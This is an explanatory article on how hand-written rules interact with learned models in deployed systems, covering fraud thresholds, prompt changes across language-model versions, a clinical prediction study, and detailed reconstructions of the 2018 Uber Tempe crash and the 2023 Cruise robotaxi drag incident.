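# Hidden interactions between hand-written rules and learned models in deployed systems

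## What rule–model interactions are and why separate tests miss them

Most deployed artificial intelligence (AI) systems combine learned models with hand-written rules. A learned model's behaviour comes from fitting it to data. A hand-written rule is behaviour that a person specified directly in code, configuration or a standing instruction to a model. For instance, a bank may use a learned model to give every card payment a fraud score between 0 and 1, and a hand-written rule to block any payment that scores 0.80 or more.

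A rule–model interaction is an effect of a rule that depends on which model it works with, or an effect of a model that depends on which rule it works with. Engineers easily overlook these effects because they tend to check the parts separately. A component test examines a rule or a model on its own, while a system test runs rules and models together as users encounter them. For the bank, a component test of the rule confirms that the rule stops a payment scoring 0.81 and lets through one scoring 0.79. A component test of the model measures how well its scores separate fraud from honest payments. Neither test measures how many honest customers will have their cards refused next week, because that number depends on both the rule and the model.

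### Where rules sit

Rules before a model, such as blocklists and limits on request length, control what reaches it. Rules after a model turn its output into action. The simplest is a threshold, a fixed cut-off that turns a model's score into a decision. Many classifiers (models that assign an input to one of several categories) need a threshold, and where it is set determines the number of false positives, the harmless cases that a classifier or filter treats as harmful. An override replaces or suppresses an action that a model or planner has chosen, as when an emergency brake overrides a driving program. Other rules around the model send doubtful cases to human reviewers. Fallback rules determine what the system does when normal operation fails, is blocked or is in doubt.

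One learned component can serve at several of these points. OpenAI offers developers a learned classifier that scores text and images for categories such as violence. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* describes how to run it inside NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks around language models, either as an "input rail" on what users send or as an "output rail" on what the model returns. OpenAI's *Moderation* suggests using the scores for routing, audit trails and human-review queues. The language model still generates its answer as usual, and OpenAI tells developers to review the moderation results before showing that answer to anyone. The developer writes the rule that determines what happens at a given score, such as 0.6.

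### Rules inside a prompt

With language models, developers can also write rules in the system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's message. It typically sets a role and a tone. Even a single sentence there makes a difference, according to *Prompting best practices*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

A line in a system prompt is hand-written like a rule in code, but its effect is learned. A computer executes "block if the score is at least 0.80" in the same way whichever model produced the score. The effect of "keep answers short" depends on how the language model interprets it, which depends on the model's training. A prompt line can therefore hardly be tested on its own, because there is no behaviour to examine without a model, and the behaviour may change with a different one.

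Model makers' own advice supports this. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* says that Claude 4 models follow instructions more precisely than their predecessors, so customers who liked the older models' habit of doing more than they were asked may now have to request it. By contrast, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Most of the removed lines had evidently stopped improving coding scores, but a line that guarded against something outside those evaluations could still have mattered.

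*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also provides measured evidence, though from models that are now outdated. The study collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice, writing product descriptions), built prompts that stated some and left out others, and compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. In 22.9% of cases, the updated version did worse on a requirement. Performance dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One minor update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely, on average, to produce skimmable text. Stating more requirements in the prompt also lowered accuracy in following them, by as much as 19%.

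### Why engineers add rules at all

The most common reason is speed, since retraining a model takes data, computing time and a new evaluation, while a programmer can change a threshold in a minute. Prompts are even quicker to change. Yang and colleagues observe that developers can revise natural-language instructions so easily that they do it often, informally and with little version control.

Legal duties are another reason for hand-written rules. A payment company may not send money to a person on a sanctions list, even if a model rates the payment as low-risk. A check against the list meets this duty in a form an auditor can read, while a model that is right in 99.9% of such cases does not meet it.

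Rare dangers call for rules because training data contain few examples of them, and handling them badly barely changes a model's average accuracy. In a self-driving car, for example, cruise control, emergency braking and a map may each propose a different speed, and designers can settle the conflict with a rule that always takes the lowest. The rule relies on slower being safer, which is usually true, but not when a sudden stop could cause a collision from behind.

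These are all sensible reasons, and a system without rules would often be worse. But whoever writes a rule makes assumptions about the model in use at the time, and those assumptions seldom appear in the code.

### Entanglement, correction cascades and undeclared consumers

The standard account of such hidden dependencies is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers (2015). They borrowed the software term "technical debt", which means the long-run burden of having built something quickly. They argued that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus system-level problems that inspecting the code does not reveal.

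Sculley and colleagues' central idea is entanglement, which means that changing one part of a learning system changes how its other parts behave. Take a model with input features x₁ to xₙ. If the distribution of x₁ shifts and the model retrains, the weights on the remaining n − 1 features may all shift too. Adding or removing a feature can do the same. They called this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extended it to learning settings, sampling methods and data selection. Entanglement also occurs in systems that combine several models. These work well when the models make different mistakes, so improving one model can lower the accuracy of the whole system if its remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the others.

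A correction cascade begins when a team has a model for problem A, needs one for the slightly different problem A′, and takes a shortcut by training a small second model to correct the first model's output. Later someone adds a third model on top for problem A″. Each layer fits the errors of the layer below, so improving the bottom model can make the final output worse unless the layers above it are retrained. In the 2015 account the corrections are learned, but a hand-written correction, such as a line that subtracts 0.1 from the fraud score of long-standing customers, creates the same dependency.

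An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the team that maintains the model. For example, another department's code might apply a threshold to predictions it reads from a log file or a shared table. When the team changes the model, the consumer's behaviour changes too, but the team doesn't know to test it.

Sculley and colleagues also described feedback loops, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. They explicitly identified the threshold problem, in which decision thresholds, often set by hand, may no longer be valid after a model updates on new data. They suggested having the system recalculate its thresholds on data held back from training. They also recommended hand-written rules called action limits. These are broad caps on, for example, how many messages a filter may mark as spam, and they trigger an alarm when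 the system reaches them. The paper's account of these mechanisms is convincing, but it draws on experience at one company and doesn't measure any of them.

### The older problem of feature interaction

Software engineers had met a similar problem long before, in telephone networks. In the early 1990s, telephone companies were adding services faster than anyone could check them against each other. Call waiting alerts a subscriber who is already on the line to a second caller. Call forwarding can send callers to another number when the line is busy. If a subscriber has both, a second call on a busy line triggers both at once, and neither design specifies which should handle the call. Engineers call this a feature interaction, in which two features that are each correct alone produce behaviour together that neither specification covers.

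*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) applies the idea to learned components. Its argument depends on specifications, which state the correct output for each input. In a program that computes taxes, every module has a specification. If the total is wrong, an engineer can find the module that broke its specification, and repairing that module never makes a correct tax return wrong. A learned model has no such specification. Engineers use machine learning where they cannot write down the desired behaviour, and they judge the result by how often it is acceptable. They cannot tell how two parts will behave together from knowing that one is 95% accurate and the other 98%.

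Improving one component can make a whole system worse, as happened with an image-captioning system in a 2017 study by Besmira Nushi and colleagues. One model detected objects, another composed sentences from the detected words, and a third ranked the sentences. For a photograph of a toy bear, the system produced "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although the picture contained no computer. When the researchers replaced the detector's output with a perfect list of the objects present, the caption got worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding the bear. The word "glasses" had probably become more prominent and led the language component to favor a sentence about a person over one about a toy wearing glasses. All the parts are learned, so the example shows an interaction between models and applies to interactions between models and rules only by analogy.

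Kästner and colleagues conclude that testing components separately is not enough, even for conventional software, and that designers should expect interactions and decide in advance how to resolve them, as with the lowest-speed rule for cars. Ten rules that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations even with a single version of the model, so testers need methods for choosing which combinations to test.

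Later research has focused on other problems. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies and sorted their contents into 31 types of debt. Problems with data appeared in 45% of the studies, improvised code for joining components in 30%, inadequate testing in 28% and undeclared consumers in 10%. Entanglement and correction cascades appeared in four studies each, under 7%. These figures count papers, not how often the failures occur in deployed systems, and researchers may well seldom get to study an effect that component tests miss. Tukur and colleagues also use "correction cascade" more broadly than the Google engineers did, for any repair that causes a defect elsewhere. In their example, a company moves the threshold on a model that predicts which customers will leave, and this disrupts marketing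 software that sorted customers by the old threshold. The company has changed a rule that another rule depended on, while the model has stayed the same.

### A two-by-two definition

With two models and two rules the notion of interaction becomes exact. Let Y(model, rule) stand for any outcome of interest, such as the number of honest payments that a system blocks. Under the old rule, replacing the model changes the outcome by

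Y(new model, old rule) − Y(old model, old rule).

Under the new rule, the same replacement changes it by

Y(new model, new rule) − Y(old model, new rule).

An interaction exists when these two differences are unequal, and the gap between them is its size.

In an invented example, a company handles 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. It has an old and a new fraud model and can set the blocking threshold at 0.80 or 0.93.

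| Threshold | Old model: frauds blocked | Old model: good payments blocked | New model: frauds blocked | New model: good payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 400 |
| 0.93 | 45 | 15 | 70 | 40 |

The company installs the new model and leaves the threshold at 0.80. The system now catches 80 frauds instead of 60, but it blocks 400 good payments instead of 50, so five out of six blocked payments are good.

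Yet the new model is better. At a threshold of 0.93 it blocks 110 payments, as many as the old model blocked at 0.80, and 70 of them are frauds, compared with 60 for the old model. The new model ranks payments better but also gives higher scores, so its 0.93 is roughly equivalent to the old model's 0.80. The upgrade is harmful if the threshold stays at 0.80, but raising it to 0.93 makes the upgrade an improvement.

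Changing the model adds 350 false blocks at the old threshold but only 25 at the new one, so the interaction is 325 false blocks. Raising the threshold prevents 35 false blocks with the old model and 360 with the new one, which is also a difference of 325. This difference can't be attributed to the model or the threshold alone, because it comes from their combination. Its size depends on the outcome measured. The new model catches 20 more frauds at one threshold and 25 more at the other, a difference of only 5, so a team that tracked only frauds caught would conclude that the upgrade had gone smoothly.

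Both parts would have passed their component tests. The code still blocks at 0.80, as its test requires. The model would usually be tested with a ranking measure such as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen good payment. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of loan-scoring models, notes that isotonic regression, a method for correcting predicted probabilities, leaves the ranking unchanged. A ranking test therefore cannot reveal that scores have drifted upwards together.

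OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so custom policies that rely on the model's scores may need recalibration. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, Kivlichan announced scores that track the true probability of a violation more closely and should stay more consistent from one model to the next. If a score of 0.80 always meant an 80% probability of a violation, fixed thresholds would keep working through many upgrades.

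A hospital study shows that the effect of changing a model can depend on the rule applied to its output. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, used records of 78,475 emergency visits to predict which patients the hospital would admit. They compared a model retrained on its old inputs with a new model that also received laboratory results, which 83% of visits had. The added data raised AUROC from 0.767 to 0.802. At the same risk cut-off, the new model flagged 23.2% of visits, compared with 20.0% for the retrained model. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, it flagged only 5.8%, compared with 18.8% for the retrained model. Using separate cut-offs for patients with and without results raised the new model's figure to 18.7%. The retrained model's figure would stay at 18.8% under this rule, because the researchers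 derived the cut-off for patients without results from that model's own flag rate. Switching to the new model therefore lowered the share of these patients flagged by 13 percentage points with a single cut-off, but by almost nothing with separate cut-offs.

The new model's probabilities for untested patients were closer to the truth than before, so poor calibration did not cause the problem. Siddappa and colleagues looked for the cause by ablation, removing one part of the system and measuring what changed. On a list of the riskiest 20% of visits, the retrained model caught 18.8% of admitted patients without laboratory results, and the full new model caught 4.2%. A version that received no laboratory values, only whether any existed, caught 9.6%. Much of the loss came from the model having learned that untested patients are usually less ill. This is true on average, but it pushed the sick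 untested patients below the cut-off. The fixed cut-off failed in the same way on records from a second hospital. The upgrades were simulated on past data, so the study shows what the combination would do but does not document actual harm.

Prompts are like thresholds in this respect. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers six families of language models that judged whether documents answered search queries, each using two prompts. The UMBRELA prompt gave no worked examples, and the EXAM prompt relied on a rubric. For nearly all the families, the same upgrades lost far more of the earlier version's abilities under EXAM than under UMBRELA. Developers commonly upgrade by changing one model identifier in an existing pipeline, assuming the newer model will do everything the older one did with the same prompt.

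## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: tracking and braking rules applied to unstable object labels

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, hit her at 39 mph. Its sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. For about four of those seconds, the software tracked her but predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. When it finally predicted a collision, a hand-written rule delayed braking for one second, which left 0.2 seconds before impact.

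The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash for 20 months. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (HAR-19/03, 2019), is the main public source on the crash. It lists the software's tracking and braking rules with their numerical limits, and includes a log of the labels the software assigned to Herzberg as the car approached.

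### The software and its rules

The car had eight radars, a ring of cameras, and a lidar on its roof, which measures distances with laser light. In the conference talk *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, Ranney, an engineer who worked on Uber's simulators, described how the software used the sensor data. Perception turns the data into a list of objects, each with a label and a record of its movement. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning then chooses a path for the car, and controls carry it out through the steering, brakes and accelerator.

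Ranney called perception "mostly learned models", which Uber trained on driving data in which people had drawn boxes around objects. Prediction combined hand-coded algorithms with learned models. But the talk was general, and Ranney did not tie it to the software version in the crashed car. The NTSB mentions machine learning only once, in a remark about how developers generally build such systems. The classifier that labelled Herzberg was very probably a learned model, but the NTSB does not confirm this or explain why her label kept changing. The cause may have been the classifier itself, or the scheme by which the software prioritised some sensors over others, which may have been hand-written.

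The rules are much better documented. Perception could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. Prediction then combined a goal typical of that label with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. An object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane, for example, normally received the goal of driving along that lane. Three further rules applied:

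- When an object's label changed, prediction stopped using its tracking history.
- An object labelled "other" received no goal. Prediction treated it as static, and the car did not count it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk received no explicit goal. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's observed movement, but only while the label stayed "pedestrian".

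### From first detection to impact

The car was heading north in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was walking east, from the car's left to its right. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. The first label came from radar and the later ones from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
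| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
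| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At 5.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 350 feet ahead of the car, where two left-turn lanes begin to form beside the median. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later as an unknown object. The system had no earlier positions for her and could not determine her speed, so it treated her as static when predicting her path.

At 4.2 seconds the label changed to "vehicle", and the prediction software discarded the second of lidar history and again treated Herzberg as static. By 3.9 seconds the new label had some history, so the software predicted that she would drive straight ahead in the left lane, the goal it assigned to vehicles. She had just entered that lane on foot and was crossing it. Over the next second or so the label switched back and forth several times. After each switch the software treated her as static again, and whenever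 a label persisted, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

The same thing happened when the label became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. By 2.5 seconds the software again predicted movement along the left lane, and it kept that prediction for one second while she walked towards the car's lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software labeled her "other". It planned a path around her on the right. That path would have suited a stationary object, but she was walking to the right, so it led towards where she was going. At 1.2 seconds, the label returned to "bicycle", and the software predicted that she would be fully in the car's path. The car could no longer steer around her, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

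### Why the tracking rules looked reasonable

The NTSB gives no reason for the rule that discarded tracking history, but the rule may have been meant to keep one object's history from being applied to another. If a label suddenly changes from "vehicle" to "pedestrian", the software may have treated two objects as one, such as a parked car and a person stepping out from behind it. The car's old positions could then give the person a false speed and direction.

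According to the NTSB, the software treated unknown objects as static because it could not assign a typical direction of travel to something it had not identified. Unknown objects are also common. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a commentary on the crash, notes that an object is often not identified when it is first detected at a distance. *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver*, by the same commentator, lists sensor ghosts, blowing debris and birds among the things a car should ignore. A car could hardly drive if it expected each of these to cross the road.

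The crosswalk rule is harder to defend because Uber knew that some people walk into traffic. Most do not, and a car that expected everyone beside a road to do so would brake constantly. But according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the company trained its human operators to deal with jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers on test drives. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

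Each of these rules works reasonably well with a classifier that settles on the right label early and keeps it. The software would then have kept a continuous history of Herzberg as a pedestrian, and could have predicted her crossing from her movement even without a goal. Because her label kept changing, the rules made the software discard that history and treat her as standing still or travelling with the traffic.

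Testing a classifier alone can miss this problem. Suppose two classifiers each label an object correctly in 90 of 100 successive frames. The first makes its ten errors in a row, so the label changes twice, at the start and end of the run. The second makes its errors one at a time, so the label changes 20 times. Both are 90% accurate, but under Uber's rule the second causes the software to discard the tracking history ten times as often. This difference would matter much less if prediction kept the history through label changes.

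Lost history only partly explains the wrong predictions. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed "bicycle", so the software had a growing record of Herzberg's movement across the lane, but it still predicted that she would travel along the lane. Apparently the goal that came with the label outweighed up to a second of observation. The NTSB attributes the wrong predictions to three causes: the software never identified her as a pedestrian, it discarded her history at each change of label, and it could not assign the goal of jaywalking. The published data do not show how much each contributed.

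The NTSB is also inconsistent about why she never received the label "pedestrian". In one passage it attributes this to the absence of a crosswalk and a design that did not consider jaywalkers. In another it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and that identifying pedestrians is hard for any automated driving system. IEEE Spectrum reported in *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, published before the final report, that the software could label people as pedestrians only near a crosswalk. The second explanation is more likely, because the software had a rule for predicting the movement of pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would make no sense if it could not label them there. In that case, the perception system failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and the crosswalk rule affected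 only how the software used a label to predict movement.

### One second without braking

In ordinary driving, the software changed speed and direction gradually. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk, the rate at which acceleration or deceleration changes, of more than 5 m/s³.

An emergency triggered "action suppression", an override that withheld braking for one second. Meanwhile, the software checked whether the hazard was real and calculated an alternative path, or the operator took over. The operator received no alert when the second began, although IEEE Spectrum reported that the car alerted her then.

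If the hazard remained afterwards and the operator had not acted, the car followed a fallback rule. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. The car would therefore not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

In Tempe, action suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact. At 43 mph, a car braking steadily at 7 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop, and only about 22 metres remained. When the one-second suppression ended, the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It is unclear from the data whether the slowdown started before the operator turned the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

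Braking during the suppressed second could have reduced the car's speed by at most 7 m/s, or about 16 mph, which would have required braking at 7 m/s² for the full second. The actual reduction would have been smaller because the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ prevented immediate full braking. Deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained, and would have reduced the speed by only ½ × 5 × 1² = 2.5 m/s, or about 6 mph, in the first second. The car did lose almost 3 mph during the suppressed second because it was already slowing for a planned right turn.

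Removing action suppression but keeping the jerk limit would therefore have lowered the impact speed only modestly. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which allows one second of braking to slow the car by about 5.8 m/s (13 mph). The harm done by the suppression rule depended on the jerk limit and on how late the software detected the danger.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the software detected a hazard that did not exist and the car might respond with an extreme manoeuvre. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's first findings, gives Uber's aim as reducing "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". A car that brakes hard for no visible reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous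 mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though the NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It objected to combining that delay with a rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable.

The way the software defined an emergency made the one-second delay more dangerous. If the software recognised a hazard early, gentle braking was enough and the situation never counted as an emergency. The delay therefore applied to hazards that appeared suddenly or that the software recognised late, when there was least time to spare. A system with good perception would rarely have applied the rule to someone crossing an open road, as Herzberg was, but given Uber's perception and prediction, the delay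 used up five-sixths of the time left before impact.

### The disabled Volvo brakes

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, a Volvo system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's design switched it off whenever the self-driving software controlled the car. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the car's brake module could not prioritize between them if both commanded braking. The braking conflict was a feature interaction, like the one between call waiting and call forwarding, and Uber resolved it by disabling one system.

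After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the variations, the car missed her because its slower approach gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and City Safety's stated range for pedestrians ended at 43 mph, about the car's speed at that moment. The simulation shows what the brakes could have achieved after a timely detection, but it is weaker evidence that the system would have detected the pedestrian at night. However, a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the simulation's result. The test recreated the conditions on a closed course with a moving dummy pushing a bicycle, and a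 standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

In Volvo's simulation, City Safety began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency. Much of the difference between the two systems was in what they did next. City Safety would have braked at once and could brake harder than Uber's limits allowed, while Uber's software waited one second and then did not brake hard. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing its full capabilities.

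### The human operator

With City Safety off and its own emergency braking restricted, the car depended on its human operator. Uber required operators to watch the road, keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal, and intervene in an emergency.

The operator that night streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put the phone. On the previous loop of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Her last long glance lasted from about six seconds to about one second before the impact.

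The Board determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Automation complacency is the decline in attention that occurs when people supervise a machine that seldom fails. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department. The Board included the tracking and braking rules in its findings on risk but not in its statement of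 probable cause.

Describing only the software would be misleading, because an operator watching the road would probably have prevented Herzberg's death, or at least reduced the force of the impact, whatever labels the software produced.

But the software's rules also relied on the operator. Action suppression was meant to give the operator time to take over, yet the car gave no alert when the one-second suppression period began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be of any use. In autumn 2017 Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the operator-facing cameras. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well when a system seldom fails. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which made the software look more dependable and probably made the operator less likely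 to notice a failure.

### The changes after the crash and the replay

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber said it regretted the crash and had made critical improvements (Fortune, 2019).

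Uber changed most of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash. City Safety now stayed on during automated driving. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo when each system should have priority.

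Uber gradually shortened the action suppression delay and tested the effect before removing the rule. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. The rule may still have been necessary in March 2018, because the cars then ran older software and drove at up to 45 mph. If the newer perception software produced fewer false alarms, the better model may have made it safe to remove the rule.

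Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of about 88 metres. The software predicted that she would cross the road and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash. At the same point, the March software had labelled her "other" and treated her as static. Stopping from 44 mph within 88 metres takes steady braking of about 2.2 m/s², far below the emergency limit, so even the old suppression rule would probably not have applied.

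The replay cannot show which change made the difference. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, by the agency's investigators, notes that the September software contained other changes besides those to tracking and braking. The correct label suggests that perception had improved too, since keeping an object's history does not by itself turn a "vehicle" into a "pedestrian". A two-by-two comparison of perception and rules would need four outcomes, and the NTSB's reports contain only two:

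| | March 2018 rules | September 2018 rules |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 perception | Fatal collision at 39 mph | Not reported |
| September 2018 perception | Not reported | No collision in Uber's simulation |

The missing outcomes matter because either change alone might have been enough for the software to predict Herzberg's crossing. The new rules would have kept her positions through every change of label, so they might have worked with the old perception even if it never identified her. The old rules might have predicted the crossing from her speed if the new perception had given her a steady "pedestrian" label. An ablation that reversed one change at a time could have separated these effects.

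Uber had a simulator suited to such an experiment. Ranney described it as feeding recorded sensor data through the whole software, from perception onwards. Other road users in the simulator repeated their recorded movements regardless of what the car did, but this limitation matters little for the seconds before the car first reacts.

A second simulator was less likely to reveal the problem. The slides for Ranney's *Inside a Self-Driving Uber* (2018), dated twelve days before the crash, show a game engine that replaced perception and passed a ready-made list of objects to prediction and planning. Engineers could use it to vary a pedestrian's walking speed and see how the car responded. But if the simulated pedestrian kept the same label, the rule that discarded tracking history would never have taken effect. Ranney did not say whether Uber's simulated objects changed labels.

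## Robotaxi fallback rules: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi with nobody at the wheel. When its software fails, it depends on its own fallback rules and on remote staff, whereas Uber's test car in Tempe carried an operator who was supposed to step in. Such rules have failed in San Francisco in two different ways. On October 2, 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across the city, and cars belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, blocked streets while they waited for remote staff to confirm that they could go.

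### Minimal risk condition

When a self-driving car cannot continue driving normally, its fallback rules should bring it to a "minimal risk condition". The SAE International standard J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the risk need not be the lowest possible.

Cruise ranked its cars' malfunctions in five "degraded states", each with its own fallback. A car with a moderately serious fault pulled over to a safe place at the side of the road. If it had partly lost its main driving functions, it slowed gradually while avoiding dangerous places such as intersections. It stopped quickly in its lane only if it had lost those functions completely.

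Pulling over is often right, but it is safe only if the car can move without hurting anyone. Another vehicle may hit a car stopped in traffic, and the stopped car can delay buses and ambulances. Drivers usually pull over after a minor scrape for the same reasons. Cruise also had a local reason to keep lanes clear, because a long line of its stalled cars had clogged streets in San Francisco's North Beach in August 2023.

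### How Cruise's software chose between stopping and pulling over

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a "Collision Detection Subsystem" that detected collisions and chose the car's response. In many cases the car pulled over, and in others it stayed where it was, depending on who or what else was involved, which part of the car took the impact, and how severe the collision seemed.

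Exponent, an engineering firm, analysed the crash for Cruise, which released the firm's report with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). According to the report, the software registered a possible collision when several data streams together exceeded a varying threshold. It then sorted the object into one of two groups. The first was motor vehicles and other large objects. The second was vulnerable road users, meaning people outside vehicles, along with small objects and anything the software had not identified. Finally, the software used the object's last tracked position to estimate whether the impact was on the front, rear, left or right of the car.

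Treating unidentified objects as vulnerable road users was a sensible precaution. In Tempe, Uber's software had lost track of a pedestrian's movement whenever it changed her label. Labels also changed in the Cruise crash, but Exponent found that this did not affect the response, because the rule treated an unknown object the same as a pedestrian. The rule did not protect against an error about the person's location.

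### The crash on October 2, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were crossing Market Street side by side. The Cruise car was in the right-hand lane and had no passengers. On the far side, a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

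| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.3 | The software correctly labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side collision |
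| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | The software detects abnormal wheel rotation and enters a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Just before the impact, the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar sensors, which could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore estimated her position incorrectly and registered a side impact, although she was in front of the car. It responded with an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the lane at the edge of the road, instead of the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal impact with her. The car dragged her forward about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

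A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have satisfied the rule without moving. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed still even though the software had the impact location wrong.

Another fallback rule ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel turned at a different speed from the other wheels. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car, without recognising that someone was underneath. According to Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon computer engineer who studies self-driving car safety, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

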